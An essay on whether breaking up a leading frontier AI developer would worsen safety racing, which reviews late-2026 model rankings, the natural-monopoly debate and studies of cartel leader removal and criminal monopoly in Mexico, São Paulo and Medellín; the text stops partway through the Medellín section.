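# Would Breaking Up a Dominant Frontier AI Developer Intensify Dangerous Racing?

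## What a breakup, a dominant developer and a race are

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the group at the end of 2026. Some politicians and legal scholars think these companies hold too much power over a technology on which much of the economy may come to depend, and want governments to break up the largest of them. Many people who study the dangers of advanced AI fear that companies in close competition will build and release powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. A breakup might reduce the largest companies' power but increase this danger, because it could leave more companies competing to build the most capable models.

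No government has yet split up a frontier AI developer, so there is no direct evidence of how doing so would affect safety. The evidence has to come from mathematical models of races, industries that governments did break up, the conduct of AI developers so far, and criminal organizations that lost their leaders or splintered.

### The terms

A breakup is the forced division of a company by a court, an agency or a statute. The textbook example is the US Supreme Court's 1911 decision against Standard Oil, which split the company into 34. A court order to sell just one part of a company, called divestiture, also counts as a breakup. Voluntary departures do not count, although they can also add a rival, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

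A horizontal split turns one developer into two or more developers of the same kind. For example, a court could make OpenAI divide its researchers, computing contracts and models between two new companies that both continue training frontier models. Vertical separation separates a developer from its cloud, chip, search or investor business. This would happen if Google had to sell its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but kept its search engine and data centers. Only a horizontal split adds a competitor at the frontier, but vertical separation changes how much money and computing power an existing competitor can draw on, which could speed it up or slow it down.

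A developer's lead is how far ahead it is of the next developer, in months or in measured capability. A dominant developer is a frontier developer whose lead or market power lets it decide how fast to move without much regard for rivals. For example, a company a year ahead of everyone else could spend three months on extra tests and still release first, while a company only two weeks ahead would lose its lead.

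Racing means choosing speed over safety because a rival might otherwise get ahead. A company is racing if it plans to release a model in June, hears that a competitor will release one in May, and releases its own in April with the safety tests half done. A company with no rivals that hurries to please its investors is not racing. Racing leads to corner-cutting, which means that a developer spends less on testing, security or safety research, or releases sooner, than it would choose to without rivals. For example, a company might give outside testers one week with a model when it would have given them six if it had no rivals.

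This last definition is hard to apply because it compares what a company did with what it would have done without competitors, which nobody observes. But it does distinguish danger caused by competition from danger with other causes. If a developer's managers care little about safety and would test just as little without competitors, the developer is dangerous, but competition is not the cause and a breakup would not have created the danger.

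### The market in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's best model had 50. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 17, Anthropic was back in front with Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65, compared with a median of 40 for comparable models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had just entered in second place, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).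 The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Four points separate the best models of three companies, and the order depends on the test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the research group Epoch AI's own index. After OpenAI's release, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic and OpenAI level at 174 and called the frontier "a two-horse race", with annualized revenue of about $81 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from chip design to law.

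Whether Google counts as a third leader depends partly on the month. Until the end of September, it had gone more than seven months without a new model in its top class. Then a single release drew level with GPT-6 Astra on a public index, scoring 23 points above Google's previous model of that kind, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A large gap on the index can therefore close with one release, though few companies have Google's money and its own supply of chips, so its recovery may be a poor guide to how fast an ordinary laggard can catch up. Companies outside the leading three are also competitive in some areas. On the day Gemini 4 Carbon topped the index, models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all beat it on one of the component tests, which measures office-type knowledge work.

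Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. The lag is longer in some fields, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The measured difference also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index with more private questions, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although the models themselves had not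 changed.

All these numbers are for models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer than the public one, or belong to a different company. A company deciding whether to rush will care about those private models.

On the public evidence, though, no frontier developer is dominant in the sense defined above. A company about three points ahead of the next, which lost first place and regained it within a month, cannot ignore its rivals. The breakup of a dominant developer is therefore partly hypothetical, but it could become a real case if a company opened a long lead or bought a close competitor. Today, a horizontal split of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would turn a close contest among three developers into a contest among four, which differs from turning one secure leader into two rivals.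 Vertical separation is less hypothetical, because Google already combines a frontier developer with a search engine, a cloud business and chip design.

### Whether the industry tends to monopoly

A dominant developer might still emerge if frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than several could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the market is a natural monopoly when C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every way of splitting Q into amounts Q₁ and Q₂ made by separate firms. Water mains are the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would add cost and bring little benefit.

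Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI industry look like this. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and find that a small group of entrenched companies controls the technology beneath a crowded market for applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer. For models, their argument builds on earlier work by Narechania and starts with costs. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company serves more users, and the biggest company has the lowest cost. A popular product also collects more records of what users ask and how they react. Its developer trains a better model on those records, and the better model attracts more users, which economists call a network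 effect. Together, the cost advantage and the network effect could make a small early lead unassailable.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both halves of the argument. They argue that fixed costs create a natural monopoly only if they are high relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering OpenAI's users at around $5 billion and the company's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. A market of that size can pay for several such training runs. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also halves every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. If the price of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years, built a parallel line for a fraction of the original cost and undercut the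 first company.

This leads to what Goldstein and Salib call fast-following. A developer can match the world's best model cheaply if it does so six months late, whereas matching it immediately costs a fortune. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib agree, but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too. Their claim that followers can match the leader's performance holds up well. On a composite of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than GPT-4, scored 95.5.

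Goldstein and Salib answer the argument from data by pointing to a change in how developers improve their models. Until late 2024, progress came mostly from training on ever more human text. Since then it has come mainly from reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a hard problem with a checkable answer, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires a large supply of well-designed problems and virtual environments. Records of user chats help little, and too much training on users' preferences can make a model flatter people. They concede that user data could matter again if models had to learn physical trades by guiding people on real jobs.

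Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, reaches a similar view from the history of digital markets, where Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm all looked secure shortly before they collapsed. He also defends partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, because he argues they give independent developers the capital and computing power they need to enter the market. If he is right, vertical separation could hinder new competition.

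The market of late 2026 fits Goldstein and Salib's account better than their opponents'. Open-weight models trail by about the interval Goldstein and Salib describe, and the leading developer keeps changing. Goldstein and Salib's cost figures now fit less well. Parekh puts commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, roughly eleven years of each company's present revenue. These commitments pay for serving users as well as for training, so they are not strictly fixed costs, but few newcomers could sign them. Everything both sides observe is consistent with an industry in which only three or four companies can afford to build the most advanced models and others can imitate them cheaply a few months later.

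The effect of a breakup depends partly on whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly. If it is, the halves of a divided company would duplicate each other's costs until one of them won. Knowing this, they would probably race hard, and the market would end up with a dominant developer again. If it isn't, a split would add one more lasting competitor to a market that already has several. The dispute over natural monopoly doesn't address safety. Goldstein and Salib say that they are "very sympathetic" to concerns about existential risk, but set them aside as a separate matter from market power. A follower six months behind can stop the leader from overcharging, but price data won't show whether it can also frighten the leader into skipping a month of tests.

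### Why look at criminal organizations

Drug-trafficking groups and similar organizations share some features with AI developers. They compete for prizes, such as smuggling routes, that bring the winner far more than the runner-up. They cannot enforce agreements in court, so each has to judge whether a rival will keep a promise of restraint. AI companies can sue one another over ordinary contracts, but an agreement among competitors to slow down is hard to verify and may itself breach antitrust law. Governments have also broken up criminal organizations often enough for researchers to measure the effects, which is not true of AI developers.

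Governments usually act against a dominant violent group by arresting or killing its leader, which is called leader removal or the kingpin strategy. This sometimes leads to fragmentation, in which more separate organizations compete for the same prize. The proposed comparison likens leader removal to the breakup of a dominant developer, and violence to corner-cutting on safety. Both violence and corner-cutting have drawbacks for the organization, but become more tempting when a rival may strike or release first. Much of the harm from either falls on people outside the contest. If violence reliably rose after governments removed the leaders of dominant groups, that would be some reason to expect more corner-cutting after a breakup.

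No published study appears to apply the evidence on criminal groups to AI, so the comparison is a new argument and needs to be justified. It could fail in several ways. For instance, a leader's arrest leaves lieutenants to fight for control, while a court that divides a company can appoint managers and assign property for both resulting companies. Skipped safety tests are also harder to count than murders because they may leave no trace.

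## What removing cartel leaders did to violence in Mexico

Much of the evidence on leader removal comes from Mexico. In December 2006 the new president, Felipe Calderón, sent 6,500 federal troops into the state of Michoacán to fight drug-trafficking organizations, and by 2011 about 45,000 troops were involved. According to *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón et al., 2015), his government seized less cocaine and destroyed fewer drug crops than its predecessor but pursued leaders much harder. In March 2009 it published a list of the 37 traffickers it most wanted, and by January 2011 its forces had captured or killed 20 of them.

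Killings rose over the same years. The political scientist Brian Phillips, in an article for Good Authority, put the national homicide rate at about 8 per 100,000 people in 2007, 23 in 2011 and 17 in 2014. The increase began abruptly in January 2008, when the government captured Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, the first cartel leader caught in the campaign. This timing prompted *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015), which studies whether such captures caused the violence.

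Other factors could also have increased the violence. Soldiers were moving into several states, a US ban on assault weapons had lapsed in 2004, and Colombia was seizing more cocaine, which raised the price of the drug and the value of smuggling routes. To isolate the effect of removing leaders, researchers had to compare places that lost a leader with similar places that did not, or that lost one at another time.

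### Leaders and lieutenants

Between December 2006 and December 2010, the government captured or killed 18 top leaders and 119 lieutenants of seven cartels. A leader coordinates the lieutenants, who each run the cartel's business in one territory. Calderón and colleagues traced these removals to 73 municipalities and followed monthly homicides in each.

Calderón and colleagues needed a way to tell cartel killings from others. The government's list of drug-related deaths starts only in December 2006, and local officials had reasons to misreport. Death certificates go back much further but don't record motive. The researchers tried more than a million combinations of age and sex groups and found that homicides of males aged 15 to 39 best matched the rises and falls in the official list. In their main results, they therefore count killings of males in that age group as cartel-related and all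 other killings as other homicides.

The first of two comparisons used only municipalities that lost a leader at some point, and compared each one before and after its leader was removed. The second, called synthetic control, compared each municipality with a weighted average of places where no leader was removed. The weights were chosen so that the average's past homicides followed the same path as the municipality's. The matching used monthly homicides over the six months before the removal and yearly totals for the five years before that.

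The statistical model gives a coefficient β for each effect, and the percentage change is exp(β) − 1. In the six months after a leader's removal, cartel-related homicides increased by 36.5 percent relative to the twins (β = 0.311), and other homicides by 34.0 percent (β = 0.293). The comparison without twins gave nearly the same results, 31.2 and 33.9 percent. However, given the standard error, any increase in cartel-related homicides between about 7 and 75 percent would fit the data. Only 13 municipalities lost a top leader, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

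In the second half-year, the estimates were 19.4 percent for cartel-related homicides and 33.6 percent for others, and chance could explain both. The estimate for killings outside the cartels' usual age group barely changed but became less precise, so these results don't show that the violence had faded.

Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on homicides in the municipality where it happened. Over six months, cartel-related homicides were about 9 percent higher than in the twins and other homicides about 2 percent higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison covered 69 municipalities, so it had a better chance of detecting an effect than the comparison for leaders.

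In municipalities neighboring one that lost a leader, cartel-related homicides showed no clear change, but other homicides rose about 30 percent in months seven to twelve. Calderón and colleagues classed a municipality as strategic if it had an airport, landing strip, seaport, freight rail crossing or northern border crossing. They report that in the first six months, drug killings on the government's list rose 165 percent in strategic neighbors relative to other neighbors. Killings in those other neighbors fell by an estimated 30 percent, so the rise in the strategic neighbors themselves works out at about 86 percent. On death certificates, the effect was smaller and could be due to chance. After a lieutenant's capture, killings in strategic neighbors also rose relative to other neighbors, by about 25 percent on death certificates and 52 percent on the government's list.

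All these results leave out Ciudad Juárez, which had 6,437 drug-related homicides, a fifth of the national total, because no mix of other municipalities resembled it. When Calderón and colleagues included it, the effects stayed in the same direction but became very large, entirely because of that city.

### How far the violence spread

A cartel works in many places at once, so comparing a municipality only with its neighbors can miss part of the effect. Lindo and Padilla-Romo therefore mapped where each organization operated before the campaign began, using data that other researchers had gathered through automated searches of news sites and blogs. Of Mexico's municipalities, 2,224 had no detectable cartel presence, 181 had one organization, 43 had two and six had three.

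Lindo and Padilla-Romo then looked at the first capture of a senior figure from each of the five organizations or alliances active in 2006. They left out later captures because the first one might have made those easier. The five captures took place on different dates between August 2007 and December 2008, so they could separate the effect of a capture from the effects of national events that hit every municipality in the same month. They counted all homicides recorded on death certificates from 2001 to 2010.

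In the municipality where a leader was captured, the homicide rate rose by 60 to 80 percent, depending on which other factors the model controlled for, and stayed high for at least a year. In nearby municipalities where the same cartel operated, the increase was 28 percent in the first six months and 17 percent in the next six, though these estimates were imprecise. In more distant municipalities with the same cartel, the increase started at 7 percent and reached 9 percent after six months and 18 percent after a year.

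A fight among local gunmen over one arrested man's job should stay local and end when somebody wins. The increase in violence instead built for more than a year across the organization's whole territory, which looks more like lasting disorder. If breaking up an AI developer had a similar effect, the danger would continue after the two new companies started operating.

Neighboring municipalities where the captured leader's cartel did not operate showed, if anything, fewer killings. The journal version, *Kingpin approaches to fighting crime and community violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2018), reports reductions in municipalities surrounding the place of capture. Some violence may therefore have moved rather than increased. These reductions seem to conflict with the later rise among neighbors that Calderón and colleagues found, although the two teams grouped neighbors and homicides differently.

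In their 2015 paper, Lindo and Padilla-Romo estimate that the five captures caused 11,626 additional homicides nationwide, about 17 percent of all homicides in Mexico since 2007. By their estimates, the captures explain roughly a quarter of the increase in the homicide rate between 2006 and 2010. They think the true effect may be larger, because errors in the map of cartel territory would make the estimates too small. The total also includes killings that followed any later captures the first one led to.

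The estimate is based on only five captures, and their effects varied. Homicides rose immediately in Juárez Cartel territory, but only after about half a year in Gulf Cartel territory. In La Familia's territory, the increase seems to have been brief. Lindo and Padilla-Romo repeated the analysis leaving out one organization at a time and reached the same conclusion each time, so it is unlikely that one cartel produced the whole result.

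Three of the five captured men in Lindo and Padilla-Romo's sample were lieutenants, and a very large rise in violence followed the five captures. Calderón and colleagues found no clear local effect from losing lieutenants. The men in Lindo and Padilla-Romo's sample ran operations across whole regions, and each was the first senior member his organization lost, while many of the 119 lieutenants in Calderón and colleagues' study belonged to cartels that had already lost other members. This might explain the different results, but neither study tests it.

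### Whether violence falls before it rises

Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, reaches a different conclusion about the first months. In original data on Mexican criminal organizations, violence fell briefly after some removals but rose in the longer term, as groups fragmented and new ones entered the market. The brief fall followed only arrests, not killings, and only when the target was a midlevel leader.

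Phillips's results conflict less with those of Calderón and colleagues than they first appear to. Calderón and colleagues found an early rise in violence after cartels lost top leaders, while Phillips found no early fall. For the loss of lieutenants, one study found a short reduction and the other found no clear local change. The sharper disagreement is with Lindo and Padilla-Romo, who found that violence rose after lieutenants were captured.

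How the government removes a leader may also matter. Dickenson's *Leadership Removal in Mexican Drug-Trafficking Organizations* identified 25 removals between 2006 and 2010 and first examined them using monthly data from 11 states. *The Impact of Leadership Removal on Mexican Drug Trafficking Organizations* covers all 32 states over 49 months. Drug-related murders generally rose after a removal, and killing a leader preceded more violence than capturing one. Violence increased more in a cartel's home state than in the state where the leader was removed, which supports the view that the effects spread through the organization.

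The estimated increase was small, however, at 415 additional deaths in a period with more than 34,000 drug-related murders, or a little over 1 percent. Lindo and Padilla-Romo's total is 28 times as large, but they counted homicides of every kind and added up effects that lasted for years in every municipality where the affected cartel operated. Comparing entire states may also hide differences within them, since one state can contain both a very violent city and dozens of quiet towns. Most researchers find that removals raised violence, but their estimates of the share of Mexico's killings this explains range from about 1 percent to 17 percent.

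### Crackdowns that left the leader in place

Governments may crack down on places that were about to turn violent anyway, so it is hard to tell whether a crackdown caused the violence that followed. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) addresses this problem by comparing towns where the mayoral candidate from President Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) narrowly won with towns where the PAN candidate narrowly lost. The PAN led the campaign against the cartels, and its mayors tended to support it. The two groups of towns should be similar on average, so if violence later differs between them, the mayor is probably the cause.

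Dell compared towns where the PAN narrowly won mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010 with towns where it narrowly lost. The two groups had similar characteristics and similar trends in violence before the vote. After the new mayors took office, the towns the PAN won had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people each year, a gap more than three times Mexico's overall homicide rate in 2007. Drug violence doubled in the towns where the PAN lost and grew 5.5-fold in the towns where it won, and the difference lasted throughout the mayor's term.

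More than 85 percent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another, and the increases occurred mainly in the towns most valuable to them. Dell concludes that rivals were trying to seize territory from traffickers whom the crackdown had weakened.

Dell also used a map of the road network to predict where traffickers would send drugs once a PAN victory made their usual route more expensive. When a predicted route moved into a new town, the chance of a drug-related homicide there in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. This increase was much smaller than the one in the towns with the new mayors.

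Dell's study provides the strongest causal evidence of any discussed here, but it does not measure leader removal. Calderón and colleagues object that it does not directly measure what the government did. Dell partly answers this by showing that confrontations between police and criminals increased after PAN mayors took office. The result suggests that weakening an incumbent may be enough to intensify a contest if rivals see a chance to take its place, even if the government does not remove its leader or break it up. A remedy that left an AI developer whole but took away much of its computing power could have a similar effect.

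### Whether removal created more groups

Arresting a cartel leader resembles breaking up an AI developer only if it leaves more organizations competing. Jane Esberg reported for the Modern War Institute that the number of armed groups active in Mexico grew from 76 in mid-2009 to 205 in late 2020. Esberg compiled the list from groups named on Borderland Beat, a blog whose anonymous volunteers collect and translate reports on the drug war.

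The early count for the whole period was 543 groups, and the later version of the data has 473. Of these, nine are major cartels, 177 are cells that work for a larger cartel with some independence, 93 are splinters that broke away from a larger cartel, and 171 have no known connection to a larger organization. Esberg could not place the remaining 23 in any municipality. Poor or false reports may inflate the count, and a blog will miss groups that avoid attention.

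Esberg tested the kingpin strategy of removing cartel leaders by studying leaders named on US sanctions lists. The analysis covered places where a leader's group had operated in the year of the removal or the year before. On average, about one additional group started operating in the affected territory after a removal. Most were splinter groups and cells.

Esberg also examined another possible cause besides leader removals, the profits from stealing fuel. Mexico began withdrawing its fuel subsidies in 2010 and freed prices in 2017, which made stolen gasoline more profitable to sell. As prices rose, areas with more pipeline attracted more criminal groups. Most were existing groups moving into new territory, whereas leader removals were associated with new groups appearing.

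As with cartels, the number of frontier AI developers can grow through splits or new entrants. A court could divide an existing developer, but Meta, xAI and Amazon have already entered the business in the hope of profit. An increase in rivals after a breakup would therefore not prove that the breakup caused it.

Esberg does not treat the result for leader removals as proof of causation either. Major cartels were already moving into the affected areas before the removals, and a group that is losing control is easier for the government to attack. The link between the number of groups and the number of killings has a similar weakness, because valuable territory attracts both competitors and violence.

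Mexico also did not start with one dominant cartel. Lindo and Padilla-Romo count five major organizations or alliances at the end of 2006, and Dell counts six. Cartels were dominant only locally. In 2010 the most powerful groups had no competitor in 47 percent of the areas where they operated, and by 2020 this share had fallen to 29 percent. The national data are therefore much better evidence about adding rivals where several already exist, as in today's AI market, than about splitting one dominant organization in two.

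### Sinaloa and Jalisco since 2024

The Sinaloa Cartel is the best-known recent case of a split. Mexico extradited its former leader, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, to the United States in 2017. His sons and a former lieutenant then began fighting each other in Sonora, which borders the state of Sinaloa, and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel also moved in. According to Esberg, Sonora's homicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 in 2017 to more than 12 in 2021.

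In July 2024 US agents arrested Ismael Zambada, who had founded the cartel with Guzmán, at an airport near El Paso. Zambada said that one of Guzmán's sons had kidnapped him and flown him across the border. In September the followers of the two families went to war in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, and killings and disappearances in the state rose steeply. This sequence fits the pattern of the earlier studies, but cause is hard to establish. If Zambada's account is right, a quarrel inside the cartel led to his arrest, and some fighting might have followed even if US agents had never arrested him.

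On February 22, 2026, Mexican forces killed the Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, after finding his hideout in the town of Tapalpa. The United States supplied intelligence for the operation and had offered $15 million for his capture, according to RUSI's *The Limits of Decapitation*. OCCRP's *The Kingpin Fallacy* reports that his followers responded with hundreds of burning roadblocks and that relative calm followed. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* also describes a return to normal within days, even in Jalisco, but warns of later fighting.

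The early calm is weak evidence against the kingpin studies. Homicides in Gulf Cartel territory did not rise until about six months after the cartel first lost a leader, and the effect in distant municipalities was largest after a year. Calm that lasted through 2027 would be stronger evidence.

Official homicide counts can also be too low. WOLA's *The death of El Mencho and the pyrrhic victories of the war* reports that more than 400,000 people have been killed in Mexico over two decades and more than 130,000 others are missing. Many of the missing are probably dead and absent from the homicide figures. If gunmen hide more bodies during a war between factions, official counts will understate the rise in killings.

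In March 2025 Mexico's security minister credited lower-level arrests of criminal cell members with cutting homicides in the state of Guanajuato by 45 percent, according to Mexico News Daily's *Security minister*. This would fit Phillips's finding about midlevel arrests. But a before-and-after comparison of one state cannot separate the effect of the arrests from the effects of everything else that changed. Nationwide, homicides averaged 67.5 a day in the first 24 days of that month, 22 percent below the average for the previous September. Guanajuato still accounted for more than 17 percent of them.

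### Whether the captures caused the killings

Alejandro Poiré, President Calderón's security spokesman, and María Teresa Martínez argued that the pattern arose because the government intervened where cartels were already fighting. On this view, the violence led to the captures, so the captures should not be blamed for it.

The timing counts against a simple version of this argument. Calderón and colleagues found that homicides were not rising relative to the artificial twins before a leader was removed. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found that homicides stayed close to their expected level until the capture. They also found no change in domestic violence or infant mortality, which a capture should not affect. The increase in homicides was concentrated among males aged 15 to 59, the group most likely to work for a cartel.

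Troop deployments are harder to rule out as a cause of the violence, because troops often arrived before a capture. Lindo and Padilla-Romo examined nine large regional operations and found a major jump in homicides at the start of only one, in Chihuahua, where the government captured a Juárez Cartel lieutenant about six weeks later. The evidence from operations in single municipalities is less clear. Homicides rose dramatically in every municipality the government targeted, but the rise began before the operation in some places and after it in others.

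A hidden quarrel within a cartel could still explain part of the result. Suppose one faction tells the police where to find the leader. Homicides would look normal until the capture and rise afterward, although the quarrel caused both the capture and the killings. Neither artificial twins nor steady earlier trends can rule this out. A better test would compare successful attempts to capture leaders with attempts that narrowly failed, but Calderón and colleagues had no data on failed attempts.

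The agreement among the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lindo and Padilla-Romo and Calderón and colleagues studied the same campaign in the same years and counted deaths from the same death certificates. Lindo and Padilla-Romo note that the two teams worked independently and used different methods. But anything peculiar to Mexico between 2007 and 2010, such as the jump in cocaine prices, could affect both sets of results, and using a different method would not remove it.

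Some results point to no effect. *Doing More Harm than Good?* (Shepard-Moore, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, found a significant link between removals and drug-related homicides in a simple regression. The link disappeared in stricter models that allowed for lasting differences between municipalities and compared changes over time. A thesis deserves less weight than the journal articles, but this one shows how much the result can depend on what is compared. The strongest peer-reviewed evidence against a general rule comes from removals of lieutenants, after which Calderón and colleagues found no clear local rise in violence and Phillips found a temporary fall.

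The evidence that removing leaders increases violence is strongest for top leaders and for the months just after their removal. Dell's election study supports this by showing that pressure on incumbent traffickers can set off violence even where chance decided who came under pressure. The evidence is much weaker on how long the effect lasts and on whether each additional group increases violence further. In *Kingpin Strategy*, a short review of the research, Lettieri notes that further fragmentation may stop raising violence beyond some threshold. The review also cites research in which violence barely changed after a removal because the organization already had an established successor.

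## Cases where dominance kept violence low and where fragmentation did not raise it

Mexico had several large cartels when its government began capturing their leaders, but in some cities elsewhere, one criminal group has controlled most of the underworld. Researchers have compared killings in those cities before, during and after the group's rule. They wanted to test whether society may be better off with one large criminal organization than with many small ones, as James Buchanan argued in *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972).

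### Buchanan's argument

A monopoly sells less than competing firms would, and charges more. To sell one more unit, a company has to lower its price slightly on everything it sells. A monopolist bears that whole loss, so it stops expanding sooner than a small competitor, which bears little of it because most of the fall in price hits its rivals' sales. The missing sales are a loss to society when the product is bread but a gain when it is heroin, and so, as Buchanan put it, "monopoly in the supply of 'bads' should be socially desirable."

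The second part of the argument is about the police. If shootings bring more officers into a city, every criminal there loses business. When a small gang starts the shooting, most of that loss falls on other gangs, but a monopolist bears all of it and so has a reason to keep its own members under control.

Bruhn (2021), in *Competition in the Black Market*, turned this into a model. Suppose G identical gangs together sell a quantity Q of a drug at the price P = a − bQ, where a is the highest price any buyer would pay and b measures how fast the price falls as sales rise. Each unit costs a gang c + dL, where L is police effort and d is the cost that each unit of effort adds. Police effort depends on the average gang's sales, L = εQ/G, and ε measures how strongly the police respond. Each gang chooses the quantity that maximizes its own profit, and total sales settle at

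Q* = [G / (G + 1)] × (a − c) / (b + dε/G)

If the police do not respond at all (ε = 0), one gang sells half as much as a very large number of gangs would, two sell two-thirds as much, three sell three-quarters and four sell four-fifths. Going from one gang to two raises sales by a third, while going from three to four, the change that a split would bring in today's AI market, raises them by about 7 percent. A responsive police force strengthens the case for monopoly, because the term dε/G is largest when G is 1.

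This model covers only how much gangs sell, so violence needs a separate argument. *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) argues that rival drug dealers use violence to take customers and territory from one another, while a monopolist has no rival to take them from. The paper adds that this holds only if the market is hard to enter. If entry is easy, a monopolist may prefer fighting newcomers to cutting its prices, and the monopoly could be more violent than open competition.

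The main objection to Buchanan is that a group strong enough to keep order among criminals is also strong enough to threaten or corrupt the government. *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* (Sisk, 1982) reexamined his proposal on the assumption that police officers themselves supply services to criminals. If they do, it is harder to treat the police as an outside check on the monopolist.

### São Paulo

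The First Capital Command (PCC in Portuguese) began as a prison gang in the Brazilian state of São Paulo in the 1990s. By the early 2000s it dominated the state's prisons and the wholesale drug trade in the city of São Paulo. It let street dealers run their own businesses but forbade them to kill without its leaders' permission. Dealers had good reason to obey, because most could expect to go to prison eventually and would need the PCC's protection there.

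São Paulo's homicide rate fell from almost 50 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 10 in 2013. The PCC cannot have caused the whole decline, since it started before the PCC took control of the city's favelas, the poor settlements where much of the street trade takes place. Brazil also tightened its gun laws in 2003, and the state had been imprisoning many more people.

The PCC reached different favelas at different times, and Biderman and colleagues used this to isolate its effect. They dated its arrival in each favela to the first call from there to a crime hotline that named the group. They then compared monthly police reports of violent crime before and after that date in 510 favelas that the PCC entered between February 2005 and September 2009. After its arrival, violent crime fell by about 0.1 crimes per favela per month, or 11 percent of the 2005 level. Property crime did not change. Murders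 fell by an estimated 16 percent, but they are so rare in a single favela that chance could explain the drop. Almost all of the drop in violent crime came from the favelas that had been most violent in 2005.

More policing probably does not explain the result. Police usually seize more drugs and guns when they step up their work, and seizures did not rise after the PCC arrived. Residents also do not seem to have stopped reporting attacks out of fear. In victim surveys, the share of assaults in favelas reported to the police rose from 38 percent in 2003 to 54 percent in 2008.

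The dates of arrival are less convincing. In May 2006, the PCC launched coordinated attacks on the police and prison guards, and within two months the share of the sampled favelas with a recorded PCC presence jumped from 46 to 74 percent. Some callers may have learned the name from the news. The main estimates allow for a steady citywide trend in crime, but a sudden citywide change in mid-2006 could look like an effect of the PCC.

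Even if the estimate is right, the effect is small. The 510 favelas accounted for 12 percent of the city's violent crime, so an 11 percent reduction there would lower the city's total by just over 1 percent. The PCC also controlled favelas outside the sample, but its arrival can explain only a small part of an 80 percent fall in homicides.

São Paulo also supports the objection to Buchanan, because the PCC kept dealers from killing each other but could also set off a wave of killing when the state threatened its leaders. The attacks of May 2006 and the police reprisals killed more than 150 people. The PCC apparently attacked because the authorities had decided to move some of its commanders to a maximum-security prison. Afterward, the police and the PCC largely left each other alone until 2012, when fighting resumed.

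### Medellín before and after Don Berna

In Medellín, Colombia, one man's control of organized crime ended abruptly, which makes the effects of that control easier to see. *Criminal malpractice* (Blattman, 2025) describes an underworld with two levels. About 400 neighborhood gangs sell drugs, lend money and collect protection fees, and about 20 larger organizations supply the gangs and decide when they go to war. In the early 2000s Diego Murillo, known as Don Berna, brought both levels under a single hierarchy and banned unauthorized killings.

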